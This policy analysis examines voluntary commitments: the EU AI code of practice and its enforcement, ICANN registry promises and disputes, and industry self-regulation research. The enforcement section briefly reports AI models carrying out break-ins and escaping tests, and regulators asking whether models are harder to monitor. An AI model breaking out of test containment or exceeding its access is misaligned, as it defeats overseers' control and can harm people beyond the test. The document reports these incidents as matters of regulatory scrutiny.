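The second code is more directly tied to a law, the EU's AI Act. The Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

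Independent experts wrote a code of practice to help companies meet their duties under the EU AI Act, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose AI models and correspond to Article 53 of the act. The third chapter, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

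To sign the code, a company has a senior executive complete a form and emails it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company can then rely on the code to show that it complies with the act. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the code.

A signatory, for example, can document its model by filling in the form supplied with the transparency chapter. A company outside the code has to choose its own method, report it to the AI Office and explain why it satisfies the act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis", which compares the company's measures with those in the code. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

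*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The AI Act supports the expectation of smaller fines, since it requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when setting them. The Commission also promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every measure as acting in good faith.

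A company can withdraw its signature at any time, and the Commission mentions no notice period in its answers. If the Commission updates the code, it will invite signatories to sign the new version, so a company could also leave by declining.

### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, plus xAI, which had signed only part of it. The list gives no reason for the drop. It still included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, all early signatories, so the missing companies appear to be smaller ones. They may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have found that they did not provide general-purpose models. Their disappearance from the list received far less attention than Twitter's departure.

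Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories have signed the whole European code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Mistral had published no safety framework under the Seoul pledge by the end of 2025, but if its models are advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply, it now has to give one to the AI Office. The AI Office can ask for an explanation if Mistral doesn't submit a framework, though the public may never see the document.

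Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. If the measures did go beyond the Act, Meta had a sensible reason to stay out, since signing would mean accepting obligations that the law did not impose. Legal uncertainty is a less convincing reason, because a company outside the code has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate, which seems at least as uncertain as following methods the Commission has already accepted.

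xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the company accepted that part of the code promotes AI safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It therefore has the benefits of signing for safety and must show in some other way that it meets the act's rules on transparency and copyright. This is a more open form of selective commitment than Google's under the disinformation code, because the Commission notes xAI's partial signature directly beneath the list of signatories.

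A separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content has attracted many more organisations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports more than 180 on the first list. The labelling rules also apply to businesses that use AI systems without building the underlying models, so the larger number doesn't show that companies prefer that code.

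### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), its main powers are to request documents, obtain access to models for testing, order a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal.

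The European Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" and its formal powers as a fallback if those discussions prove insufficient. It had been holding these discussions for a year by the time enforcement began. An official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

The first formal step came three weeks later, on 24 August, when the AI Office sent its first requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have signed the code or found another way to comply with its three chapters.

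Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the EU sent AI developers two sets of questions. In the first, some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. The second set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

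Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name any recipients, but only 21 companies had signed the copyright chapter, so at least ten of those asked about copyright cannot have signed it. Virkkunen said that some developers did not receive the security questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Without the recipients' names, it is impossible to tell whether signing the code also spared companies some formal questions.

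If a company does not answer such a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for failing to reply.

The best-known cases so far involve OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole code. In October the Commission sent them requests about the break-ins that their models had carried out during tests, and it later sent a second round. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the subjects: how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. According to the Taiwanese news site Yam News, a Commission spokesperson would not disclose the number of incidents but confirmed on 25 November that both companies had answered both rounds.

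The European Commission may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing the investigations and could open them that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not found either company in breach.

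The outcome may depend on whether the AI Act covers the incidents, since it exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption is clear. An unnamed Commission official answered that the act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, which it did here because Hugging Face has customers in the EU. If Scannell is right, the Commission could not fine the companies over the tests even if they had broken a promise in the code, because the fines are for breaches of the act.

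These cases show that signing does not protect a company from scrutiny after a serious incident. OpenAI and Anthropic drew attention because of what their models did, so the cases are not evidence that signatories fare worse than Meta. The Commission said non-signatories might face more questions in ordinary supervision, but it is too early to tell whether Meta will.

### The duty that remains

Under both codes, a company that leaves gives up a method of showing compliance and keeps the obligation to comply.

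| | Disinformation code | General-purpose AI code |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind it | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
| Benefit of signing | Evidence that a platform has reduced its risks | An accepted way to show compliance |
| Checks on signatories | Yearly independent audit and six-monthly reports for the largest platforms | AI Office monitors adherence |
| Partial signing | Company chooses commitments for each service | Company can leave out whole chapters |
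| Duty outside the code | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Meet the same legal duties by other means |
| Highest fine under the law | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

A signatory can leave a voluntary code without removing the public's protection, provided the law covers the same subject and someone enforces it. In Europe, a company that rejects the code's safety chapter still has to convince the AI Office that it has dealt with systemic risks. The American state laws on safety frameworks leave more to the developer's discretion.

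The mechanism works less well where a code asks for more than the statute does, because a company that leaves is free of the extra commitments. Kaplan complains that the AI code goes beyond the act, and the public would lose whatever it adds if every signatory left.

### Voluntary in name only?

The DSA Observatory, an academic research project, argues that companies have little real choice about signing the disinformation code. Under Article 45 of the DSA, regulators can identify the risks a code should address, invite the largest platforms to sign, choose who else takes part in the negotiations and decide whether the commitments are sufficient. Because Article 35 is vague, regulators also have wide discretion over whom to investigate. An invitation from an authority with that much power may seem more like an order, and the Observatory sees Jourová's reaction to Twitter's departure as a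 sign that the Commission would use the threat of proceedings to make companies comply with codes.

The DSA's recitals lend this some support. They allow the Commission to consider a large platform's refusal, without proper explanation, to join a code when deciding whether the platform has broken the law. The US administration made a similar complaint about the AI code, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

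Companies have refused these codes, and none has been fined for doing so. X has stayed out of the disinformation code since 2023, Meta declined the AI code, and xAI accepted a third of it. The pressure they face comes from binding statutes that the EU adopted through its ordinary legislative process. The French Foreign Ministry's *European commission fine against X* (2025) describes compliance with one of these, the DSA, as "not optional but obligatory".

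This reply is mostly right, but it omits how far a code can shape the duties of companies that reject it. When the Commission invites a non-signatory to compare its measures with the AI code, it makes the code the starting point for judging that company too. Meta can depart from the code but will probably have to explain each departure, so it has a real choice only if the AI Office accepts good explanations. X is in a similar position, because it is still an open question whether Community Notes is an adequate answer to disinformation. If the Commission accepted that it was, this would show that a platform can comply with Article 35 in its own way.

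The practical disadvantage of staying out also depends on how much the Commission can check. The EU gave the AI Office an enforcement team of 38 this summer, according to Yam News. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, Pour Demain and others pointed out that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, the AI Office would have to trust much of what both signatories and non-signatories tell it.

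## Voluntary promises in ICANN contracts

Top-level domains are the endings of internet domain names, such as .com or .pharmacy, and the organisations that run them are called registry operators. An operator keeps the database of names under its ending and usually sells them through retailers called registrars. An operator under contract with ICANN risks losing its ending if it breaks the promises in the contract, whereas a company that leaves a European code of practice keeps its right to do business in Europe.

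### From promise to contract term

In the 2012 application round, ICANN added Public Interest Commitments to Specification 11 of its registry contracts. Some commitments were standard, and ICANN imposed others on sensitive domain endings after advice from its Governmental Advisory Committee, through which states take part in its work. Applicants could also add their own promises. ICANN's *Public Interest Commitment Dispute Resolution Procedure Finalized* (2013) announced a complaints procedure for both voluntary and mandatory commitments.

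In the application round that opened in 2026, ICANN uses the term Registry Voluntary Commitments for promises that applicants write themselves. The rules are in ICANN's *Module 7 String and Application Evaluation Procedures*, part of its guidebook for applicants. All operators must still meet standard commitments, such as publishing clear registration policies and regularly checking their domains for abuse. Domain endings that suggest a regulated trade, such as .bet or .care, carry up to eight further commitments, including one that requires registrants to declare that they hold any licence they need. Applicants cannot change the wording of these commitments.

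An applicant might offer a voluntary commitment because a government or a trademark owner has objected to its plans. The public can comment on the proposal, and the applicant pays ICANN to evaluate it, which normally takes 60 to 90 days. ICANN approves a commitment only if it meets five criteria:

1. It states what the operator "must" do, not what it "may" or "might" do.
2. It is clear, detailed, objective and measurable.
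3. It specifies any limits, such as an end date.
4. It does not conflict with the law or ICANN's other rules, and should not merely repeat them.
5. It is compatible with ICANN's bylaws.

Many AI pledges would probably fail the first two because they use phrases such as "as appropriate" and "commit generally". ICANN also wants applicants to specify who will carry out a commitment and how the operator will monitor its own compliance.

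ICANN concedes that some of these commitments are not really voluntary. If an applicant offers one to settle a formal objection or to satisfy consensus advice from governments, the application cannot proceed until ICANN approves the commitment. The applicant can withdraw, but it then gives up the domain ending it wanted.

A commitment is hard to remove once it is in the contract. ICANN has no process for operators to request changes to voluntary commitments after signing, though it may propose one. It generally will not allow material changes to commitments that settled an objection, except in extraordinary circumstances. Anthropic, by comparison, could use its own amendment process to drop its promise to pause. An applicant that wants more freedom can put a promise in its own policies or in a separate agreement with the objector, but ICANN will not enforce it there.

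The new commitments have not yet been tested in a dispute. In October 2026, ICANN's *Application Statistics* (2026) showed 481 applicants, 1,615 applications and no signed contracts. CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation* reported in November that evaluation had begun and that the period for comments and objections would run into March 2027. More applicants may therefore offer commitments as they learn who opposes them.

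### Complaint, panel and remedy

ICANN's *Public Interest Commitment Dispute Resolution Procedure* (2020) sets out how a complaint can lead to a penalty:

1. Someone who believes that a broken commitment has harmed them files a report online, with evidence.
2. ICANN checks that the report is complete, without judging its merits, and forwards it to the operator.
3. The operator has 30 days in which it can confer with the complainant. A complainant who refuses without good reason can lose the case.
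4. If they do not settle, ICANN asks the operator to explain within ten business days why it believes it is complying.
5. ICANN investigates the matter itself, refers it to a panel of three outside experts or takes no further action.
6. A panel normally decides within 15 days from the documents alone, without a hearing. ICANN pays for it.
7. If the panel finds a breach, ICANN sends an enforcement notice and the operator has 30 days to put things right.
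8. If the operator fails to do so, ICANN chooses the remedy, and can start the process of ending the contract.

Complainants have no right to a panel, because ICANN alone decides whether to call one. ICANN also has "sole discretion" over the remedy at the last step, and can impose none. The procedure allows financial sanctions only against repeat offenders. An operator that disagrees with the outcome can use the dispute mechanisms in its contract, but a complainant has no appeal under the procedure. Complainants who repeatedly file weak reports can also lose the right to file more.

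### The .pharmacy dispute

ICANN's best-documented case concerned .pharmacy, a domain that the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP) runs for pharmacies and related businesses that meet its standards. Like every operator in the current round, NABP had promised to run its domain transparently by "establishing, publishing and adhering to clear registration policies".

In June 2017, Canadawide Pharmacy applied to register canadawidepharmacy.pharmacy. NABP rejected the application that December, citing "several connections" between Canadawide and a network of pharmacies that shipped drugs to places where they had no licence. Canadawide complained to ICANN on 9 March 2018 that it could not correct or explain these connections, because NABP had not told it what they were.

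The panel's report, which Serad (2018), in *Notice of Breach of Registry Agreement*, attached to ICANN's letter to NABP, unanimously found a breach. It identified three faults in the rejection:

- NABP had not specified the connections or given evidence for them. It cited one example, the words "Medisave Pharmacy" on a faxed licence document, only after Canadawide had complained.
- NABP wrote that Canadawide had belonged to the Medisave group "until recently", but the panel read NABP's standards as covering only current affiliations.
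- NABP had not shown that Canadawide's website linked to any of the eight sites it objected to. One panel member checked and found no such links.

The second finding is open to question. NABP's standards defined affiliates to include businesses that "have shared" owners with the applicant. The panel quoted these words but did not discuss them at that point. NABP could have raised this at a hearing, had there been one.

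ICANN sent the breach notice on 12 July, four months after the complaint. It gave NABP until 11 August to submit a plan, with dates and milestones, to correct the faults and prevent new ones. NABP also had to publish a contact for abuse reports, because ICANN had found in a separate check that it had not done so. If NABP failed to comply, ICANN could begin terminating the contract. ICANN did not order NABP to register Canadawide's name, so a complainant can win without getting what it wanted. ICANN's public page on these disputes, *Public Interest Commitment Dispute Resolution Procedure (PICDRP)*, records the panel's finding but not what NABP changed afterwards.

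### Fraud claims outside the promise

The only other panel decision concerned Top Level Spectrum, the operator of .feedback, a top-level domain for review sites. In October 2016, the brand protection firm MarkMonitor and several of its clients, including Adobe, Facebook and Verizon, filed an 1,800-page complaint. They alleged that the operator itself had registered 70 per cent of the domain's names, which matched other companies' trademarks, and had filled the sites with reviews it had paid for or copied. Top Level Spectrum denied fraud.

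Murphy (2017) reported in *feedback gTLD in breach of contract after big brand “fraud” claims* that the panel declined to rule on the fraud claims. In its contract, Top Level Spectrum had promised to make its customers agree not to commit fraud, but had not promised to avoid fraud itself. The panel did find breaches of the same transparency commitment as in the .pharmacy case. The company had not made its unusual pricing clear, had changed policies without 90 days' notice, and had reserved names for itself in a period meant for trademark owners.

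The decision shows how much depends on a promise's wording, even when a panel judges it and a contract is at stake. Complaining can also be risky. CircleID (2017) reported that Top Level Spectrum considered the breach cured and accused MarkMonitor of disclosing confidential information. Top Level Spectrum threatened to stop MarkMonitor from selling .feedback names unless it remedied the alleged disclosure within 30 days.

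Neither operator appears to have lost its contract over these findings. Both decisions were about a standard commitment, so no panel has yet ruled on a promise that an applicant chose to write. The case for turning voluntary promises into contract terms therefore rests on the contract's design and these two disputes.

### Three complaints in a year

Few people use the procedure. In its compliance figures for 2025, ICANN recorded three complaints about Public Interest Commitments. It closed all three before sending the operator a first inquiry, and none led to a breach notice. In the same year it received 455 complaints about registry operators' handling of domain name abuse, such as phishing, and closed 427 of them at the same stage.

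*Spec 11 breaches* (Hedlund, 2019), an email from ICANN's compliance department to a group representing business users, confirmed that ICANN had issued only two breach notices under the transparency commitment, to Top Level Spectrum and NABP. So by then ICANN had never used its power to enforce that promise without a panel.

Such low numbers could mean that operators keep their promises. They could also mean that few people know about the procedure or think it is worth using, since a complainant must show personal harm and may gain nothing from winning. People probably also report some problems under a separate complaint category that overlaps with the standard commitments on abuse. ICANN's figures are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

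### The only root zone that matters

ICANN can enforce these promises because it controls entry to the root zone, the central list that lets computers find every top-level domain. A company can create a top-level domain outside the root zone, but most people's browsers would not find it, so the company needs a contract with ICANN to have a comparable product to sell. Demand for these contracts remains strong. The 1,610 applications that CircleID reported include 333 from companies that want their own brand as a top-level domain.

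ICANN has the most bargaining power before the contract is signed, when the applicant has spent money but has no domain. Afterwards the contract also protects the operator. Many existing contracts allowed only immaterial changes to the dispute procedure, so ICANN worked with the registry operators' representative group to stay within that limit when it revised the procedure in 2020.

Termination is also a severe penalty, which probably makes ICANN slow to use it. It could disrupt every business and individual with a domain name under that ending, most of whom had no part in the breach. For a first offence, the procedure gives ICANN few options between demanding improvement and ending the contract. A smaller penalty, such as a fine, might be easier to impose and therefore a better deterrent.

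### Promises ICANN refuses to enforce

In June 2024, ICANN's board decided to exclude from the new contracts any voluntary commitment that restricts content. Becky Burr, a director, explained that the board had taken legal advice and concluded that ICANN's bylaws did not let it enforce such commitments, according to *ICANN*, Murphy's (2024) report from the organization's meeting in Rwanda.

Domain Incite's *ICANN content policing power grab may be dead* reported that business users, trademark lawyers and the committee that represents ordinary internet users had wanted ICANN to be able to accept these promises. The trademark lawyers distinguished between ICANN imposing rules on content and an operator volunteering to follow them. They and the business group thought the bylaws already allowed this, while the users' committee thought ICANN would need to amend them. Opponents did not want to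 weaken the limits on ICANN's mission.

ICANN has admitted that some voluntary commitments are conditions of approval, which weakens the trademark lawyers' distinction. A government could object to an application until the company volunteered to ban material the government disliked, and ICANN would then have to enforce the ban worldwide. The board's decision prevents this, but it also prevents an operator from making a credible contractual promise to keep, for example, violent images off a domain for children. The operator could still promise to restrict who may register a name.

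### Critics and ICANN's answer

The companies that won the .feedback case criticized ICANN's handling of it in comments on a review of the new domains. Writing as the .FEEDBACK PICDRP Coalition, they complained that ICANN had not told them when to expect a decision or what was in the operator's remediation plan. They described a "shocking lack of due process" and wanted changes to both the commitments and the procedure. The companies had a commercial interest in stricter rules, but their point about the plan is fair, because complainants cannot tell whether a breach has ended if they do not know what the operator agreed to do.

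ICANN also seems to have taken little care with its notice to NABP. The notice refers three times to .feedback where it should refer to .pharmacy, apparently because ICANN had reused its earlier letter.

ICANN answers that the commitments are binding and that it oversees and enforces them. It presented the 2020 revision as an improvement in transparency. Under the revised text, both sides receive the panel's communications with ICANN about its evaluation. But the operator reports its remedial measures only to ICANN, which has to tell the complainant about the breach and the enforcement notice but doesn't have to disclose the remedy. The coalition's main complaint would therefore still apply.

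### What an AI forum could withhold

AI developers depend much less on summit organisers than registry operators depend on ICANN for their place in the root zone. A company can train and sell a model without attending a summit, and exclusion from the Internet Governance Forum or the ITU would do it little harm.

The nearest equivalent in AI to ICANN's control of the root zone is the European Commission's power under the AI Act to deny a general-purpose model access to the EU market. This power is narrower than ICANN's, because a developer shut out of the EU could still sell its model elsewhere, while a domain ending removed from the root zone stops working almost everywhere. Governments that buy AI systems could also write safety promises into their purchase contracts, but this gives them leverage only over companies that want their business.

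## Why companies join, comply and leave

Technology companies lose little by breaking or leaving most voluntary arrangements. The table compares eight of these arrangements on five questions.

| Case | What did companies promise? | To whom? | Who checks? | What does a breach cost? | How does a company leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU membership | To pay a yearly fee | The ITU | ITU secretariat | Interest, suspension, exclusion | Six months' notice |
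| Internet Governance Forum | Nothing | No one | No one | Nothing | Stops attending or donating |
| Seoul pledge | To publish a safety framework and hold back models that are too risky | The public and two host governments | Non-profits, unofficially | Criticism | No procedure |
| Company safety frameworks | Whatever each company wrote | The public | Mostly the company itself | Criticism, or a fine where state law applies | Rewrites the text |
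| White House pledges | 2023: eight commitments on safety and openness. 2026: internal controls and outside audits | The US government | 2023: no one named. 2026: internal team, auditor, board committee | Criticism | No procedure reported |
| G7 code | A yearly report on 11 recommended actions | G7 governments, through the OECD | OECD staff, for completeness only | Possible removal from a web page | Stops reporting |
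| European codes | Measures that help to satisfy a law | European Commission | Auditors or the AI Office | Weaker evidence of compliance, and fines for breaking the law itself | Withdraws its signature but keeps the legal duty |
| ICANN contracts | Specific rules for running a domain ending | ICANN | ICANN, sometimes with a panel | At worst, loss of the ending | Gives up the ending |

### What separates staying from leaving

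Companies mostly left, refused or rewrote a promise when keeping it had become burdensome or soon would. Twitter's exit from the disinformation code, Meta's refusal of the AI code and Anthropic's rewritten safety framework all fit this pattern. Companies tended to stay where the promise was easy to keep, as with the G7 reports, or where leaving would mean losing something valuable, such as a domain ending.

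The formal rules on leaving seem to matter less than other factors. Some ITU members stop paying instead of giving notice, and company staff keep attending the Internet Governance Forum even though they could leave at any time.

These eight cases are well documented but are not a random sample, and the burden of each promise is mostly an inference from what companies said and did. A count of departures would also miss partial ones, such as Google's under the disinformation code. Wang and colleagues note that there is still little evidence on the strengths and weaknesses of voluntary and mandatory AI policies. Older industries have run voluntary programmes for decades, so researchers have had more to measure there.

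### Reasons to join

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, treats these programmes as clubs. A firm follows the club's rules and in return can use the club's reputation. Economists call this reputation a club good because the club can deny it to outsiders and one member's use of it doesn't reduce what is left for the others. The reputation is valuable because customers, investors and regulators usually can't see how a firm behaves and have little reason to believe what it says about itself.

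Stricter rules make a voluntary commitment's name more valuable but attract fewer firms. A larger membership makes the name better known, up to a point, but if every firm joins, customers can no longer use it to identify the good ones. The Seoul pledge has this problem even though not every firm has signed it. Its signatories include both the highest- and the lowest-graded companies in the AI Safety Index, so customers can learn very little from a signature alone.

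Firms can also share a reputation without wanting to. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites trade association figures showing that favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. When firms share a reputation, a careful firm has reason to raise its competitors' standards through a common programme, and a careless firm has reason to join so that it is mistaken for a careful one.

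Companies also join to influence rules. Multinational companies played a large part in developing ISO 14001, the best-known international standard for environmental management, and companies in the ITU help to draft technical standards. But influence is a weak reason to join if outsiders benefit from it too. Nash points out that firms can benefit from a US trade association's lobbying without joining it.

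Members may also get practical help. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep their voluntary commitments. Governments can offer more, including relief from burdensome regulation. But in a study of government-run programmes, Nash found that those with the most significant regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members. Nash attributed this to how agencies had designed the programmes.

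Finally, firms may join to prevent a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, used membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely new regulation was, and found that a greater threat led firms to reduce their toxic pollution. But *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which even fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. A weak pledge signed by every major developer could therefore do more to delay a law than a strong pledge signed by three.

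### Responsible Care

The most studied voluntary programme is probably Responsible Care. The American chemical industry's trade association launched it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and required every member to adopt it. The programme contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Firms chose their own goals and sent the association a yearly self-assessment signed by the chief executive. When King and Lenox studied the programme, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply, and one board member described its approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

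The Seoul pledge is similar in design to Responsible Care. Supporters of Responsible Care thought it could work without penalties because executives might be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, managers might come to share new values, and firms could learn from one another. Critics expected poor performers to join for protection and then do little.

King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, using the reports of toxic releases that American factories must file with the government. The data covered 1987 to 1996, including some years before the programme began. King and Lenox gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals and compared each facility's releases with those expected from a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

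Larger and better-known firms were more likely to belong, as were firms that polluted more than others in their sector. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, this gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme had slowed its members' improvement. They were more confident that it had not sped up that improvement.

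Toxic releases across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully reported large cuts in its own pollution. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme probably did not cause those cuts. No one has made such a comparison for the White House or Seoul pledges, and it would be hard to make now because most leading Western developers signed both.

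### Later evidence

Firms that choose to join may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect their pollution. King and Lenox's second method deals with this only partly, since it relies on the few plants whose status changed during the period. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed this weakness in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*

The newer study covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, and relies on the fact that a firm joins on behalf of all its plants. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of a company under pressure over a plant in New Jersey. If the pressure persuades the company to join, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Comparing plants in this way separates the effect of membership from the reasons for joining,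 provided improvements at one plant do not make it much cheaper to clean up another.

By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress. The draft, which used fewer plants and measured pollution relative to plant size, found an increase in only some of its calculations. The exact figure is therefore less certain than the finding that members did no better than non-members.

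Both studies describe Responsible Care before it required outside checks. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, the programme made independent certification mandatory for all participants in 2005.

Evidence from ISO 14001 is more encouraging. A certified facility must review its environmental practices, adopt a plan for managing them and submit to outside audits. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), examined about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that joining reduced the time they spent violating government rules. The result held after they accounted for each facility's past record and its decision to join. They suggest that audits deter deliberate violations and that the management system catches accidental ones.

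Poor performers could join ISO 14001 too, so selective admission does not explain the better result. The cost of joining may explain it. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, which would deter a firm that only wanted the label. But the ISO study measured compliance with the law, while the Responsible Care studies measured pollution, so comparing the two programmes provides weak evidence at best. Facilities also faced government inspectors whether or not they joined ISO 14001.

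Inspectors may have mattered even more in the nuclear industry. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged that the American operators' own safety institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its assessment of an operator to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The industry also had few companies and little competition. AI also has few leading developers, but they compete intensely, so the comparison only partly applies.

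Data on departures come from the UN Global Compact, a responsible business scheme that removes, or "delists", companies for not filing reports. *The delisting dilemma* reports that more than 13,000 companies had joined by the end of 2014 and about 8,300 of them were still active. *Which Firms Leave Multi‐stakeholder Initiatives?* (2022) analysed 15,853 current and former business participants and found that small and medium-sized firms were more likely to leave than large or publicly traded ones, and late joiners more likely than early ones. Firms with a local network in their country were less likely to leave.

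This does not match the best-known technology cases. Twitter and Meta were large, and Anthropic was among the first companies to adopt a safety framework. A likely reason is that the Global Compact mainly removes companies for failing to report, and reporting burdens small firms most, while the technology companies were avoiding commitments that could affect their products.

### A worked example of exit costs

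If companies leave when a promise becomes expensive to keep, penalizing them for leaving can backfire, and a simple example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose membership of a forum is worth 5 to a company, and complying with its rules normally costs 3 but has a 20 per cent chance of costing 20, perhaps because a rule turns out to require delaying a product. The company learns the cost before deciding whether to comply or leave.

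If the company can leave freely, it gains 2 in normal conditions, and if the cost rises, it leaves and gains nothing. Its expected gain is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, so it joins, but it will have left when the rules matter most.

With an exit cost of 16, a company whose compliance becomes expensive would lose 15 by staying and 16 by leaving, so it would stay. But its expected result from joining is now 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−15) = −1.4, and because it can foresee this, it never joins.

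Finally, suppose that being outside the forum costs the company 2, for example because regulators ask non-members more questions. Joining still has an expected result of −1.4, but that is better than −2, so the company joins. If the cost rises, it stays, since leaving would now cost it 18.

| Exit cost | Cost of being outside | Expected result of joining | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
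| 0 | 0 | 1.6 | Joins, then leaves if compliance becomes expensive |
| 16 | 0 | −1.4 | Never joins |
| 0 | 2 | 1.2 | Joins, then leaves if compliance becomes expensive |
| 16 | 2 | −1.4 | Joins and stays |

If staying outside costs nothing, no exit cost will make the company both join and stay through the expensive period, because it joins only when the exit cost is below 8 and stays only when it is above 15. Penalties for leaving deter companies from joining unless staying outside also costs them something.

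A commitment can work without an exit penalty if companies lose enough by being outside it. In the example, the loss would have to exceed 15. Registry operators are in roughly this position with ICANN, whereas companies lose much less by being outside the European codes.

The company in the last row loses 1.4 on average and would have been better off if the forum had never existed. Such pressure is justified only if it benefits the public.

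Potoski and Prakash describe a related problem, in which a programme's organisers tighten the rules once members have invested in it and would find it costly to leave. Firms that foresee this may stay away, even if the current rules suit them. In the example, these firms would put the chance of an expensive period above 20 per cent.

### Where the example fails

The example assumes that members comply. If no one checks, a company can remain a member, keep the benefit of 5 and ignore the rules. A penalty for leaving would then keep it in the scheme without changing its conduct. Responsible Care may have worked this way, because a firm that wanted to drop the programme had to leave its trade association too, but a firm that stayed and did little faced no explicit penalty. Industry bodies can struggle to provide credible checks. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates three AI governance mechanisms as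 unworkable under pure self-regulation, because each needs a trusted third party to verify what companies report.

The disadvantages of staying outside a commitment can also arise without government action. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which development teams work either safely or unsafely. Unsafe teams are faster and save money but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. Two teams can agree to work safely, and a team that breaks the agreement is slowed down as punishment. A team that openly declines to commit is not punished.

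In one simulation, 100 teams tended to copy the most successful strategies and could choose whether to commit to working safely. Having this choice reduced unsafe work where safety was better for the group but individual teams had reason to cut corners, and it did not suppress risk-taking where the danger was low. Teams willing to commit worked safely only with partners who also committed, so a team that refused faced a faster competitor. Some teams promised safety and cheated when punishment was weak or placed a heavy burden on those imposing it.

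In the model, a disaster harms only the team that took the risk, which is an important omission. If unsafe teams work one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the model rates unsafe development as best for the group whenever the chance of disaster is below one in three. Including harm to the public would lower that threshold, perhaps greatly.

The most serious weakness in the worked example is that it treats the cost of compliance as fixed, when that cost depends on what competitors do. Suppose 17 of the 20 is business lost to a competitor that keeps going while the company delays its product. If the competitor also had to delay, compliance would cost only 3, and the company would stay without any exit penalty. Anthropic made a similar argument for dropping its general promise to pause.

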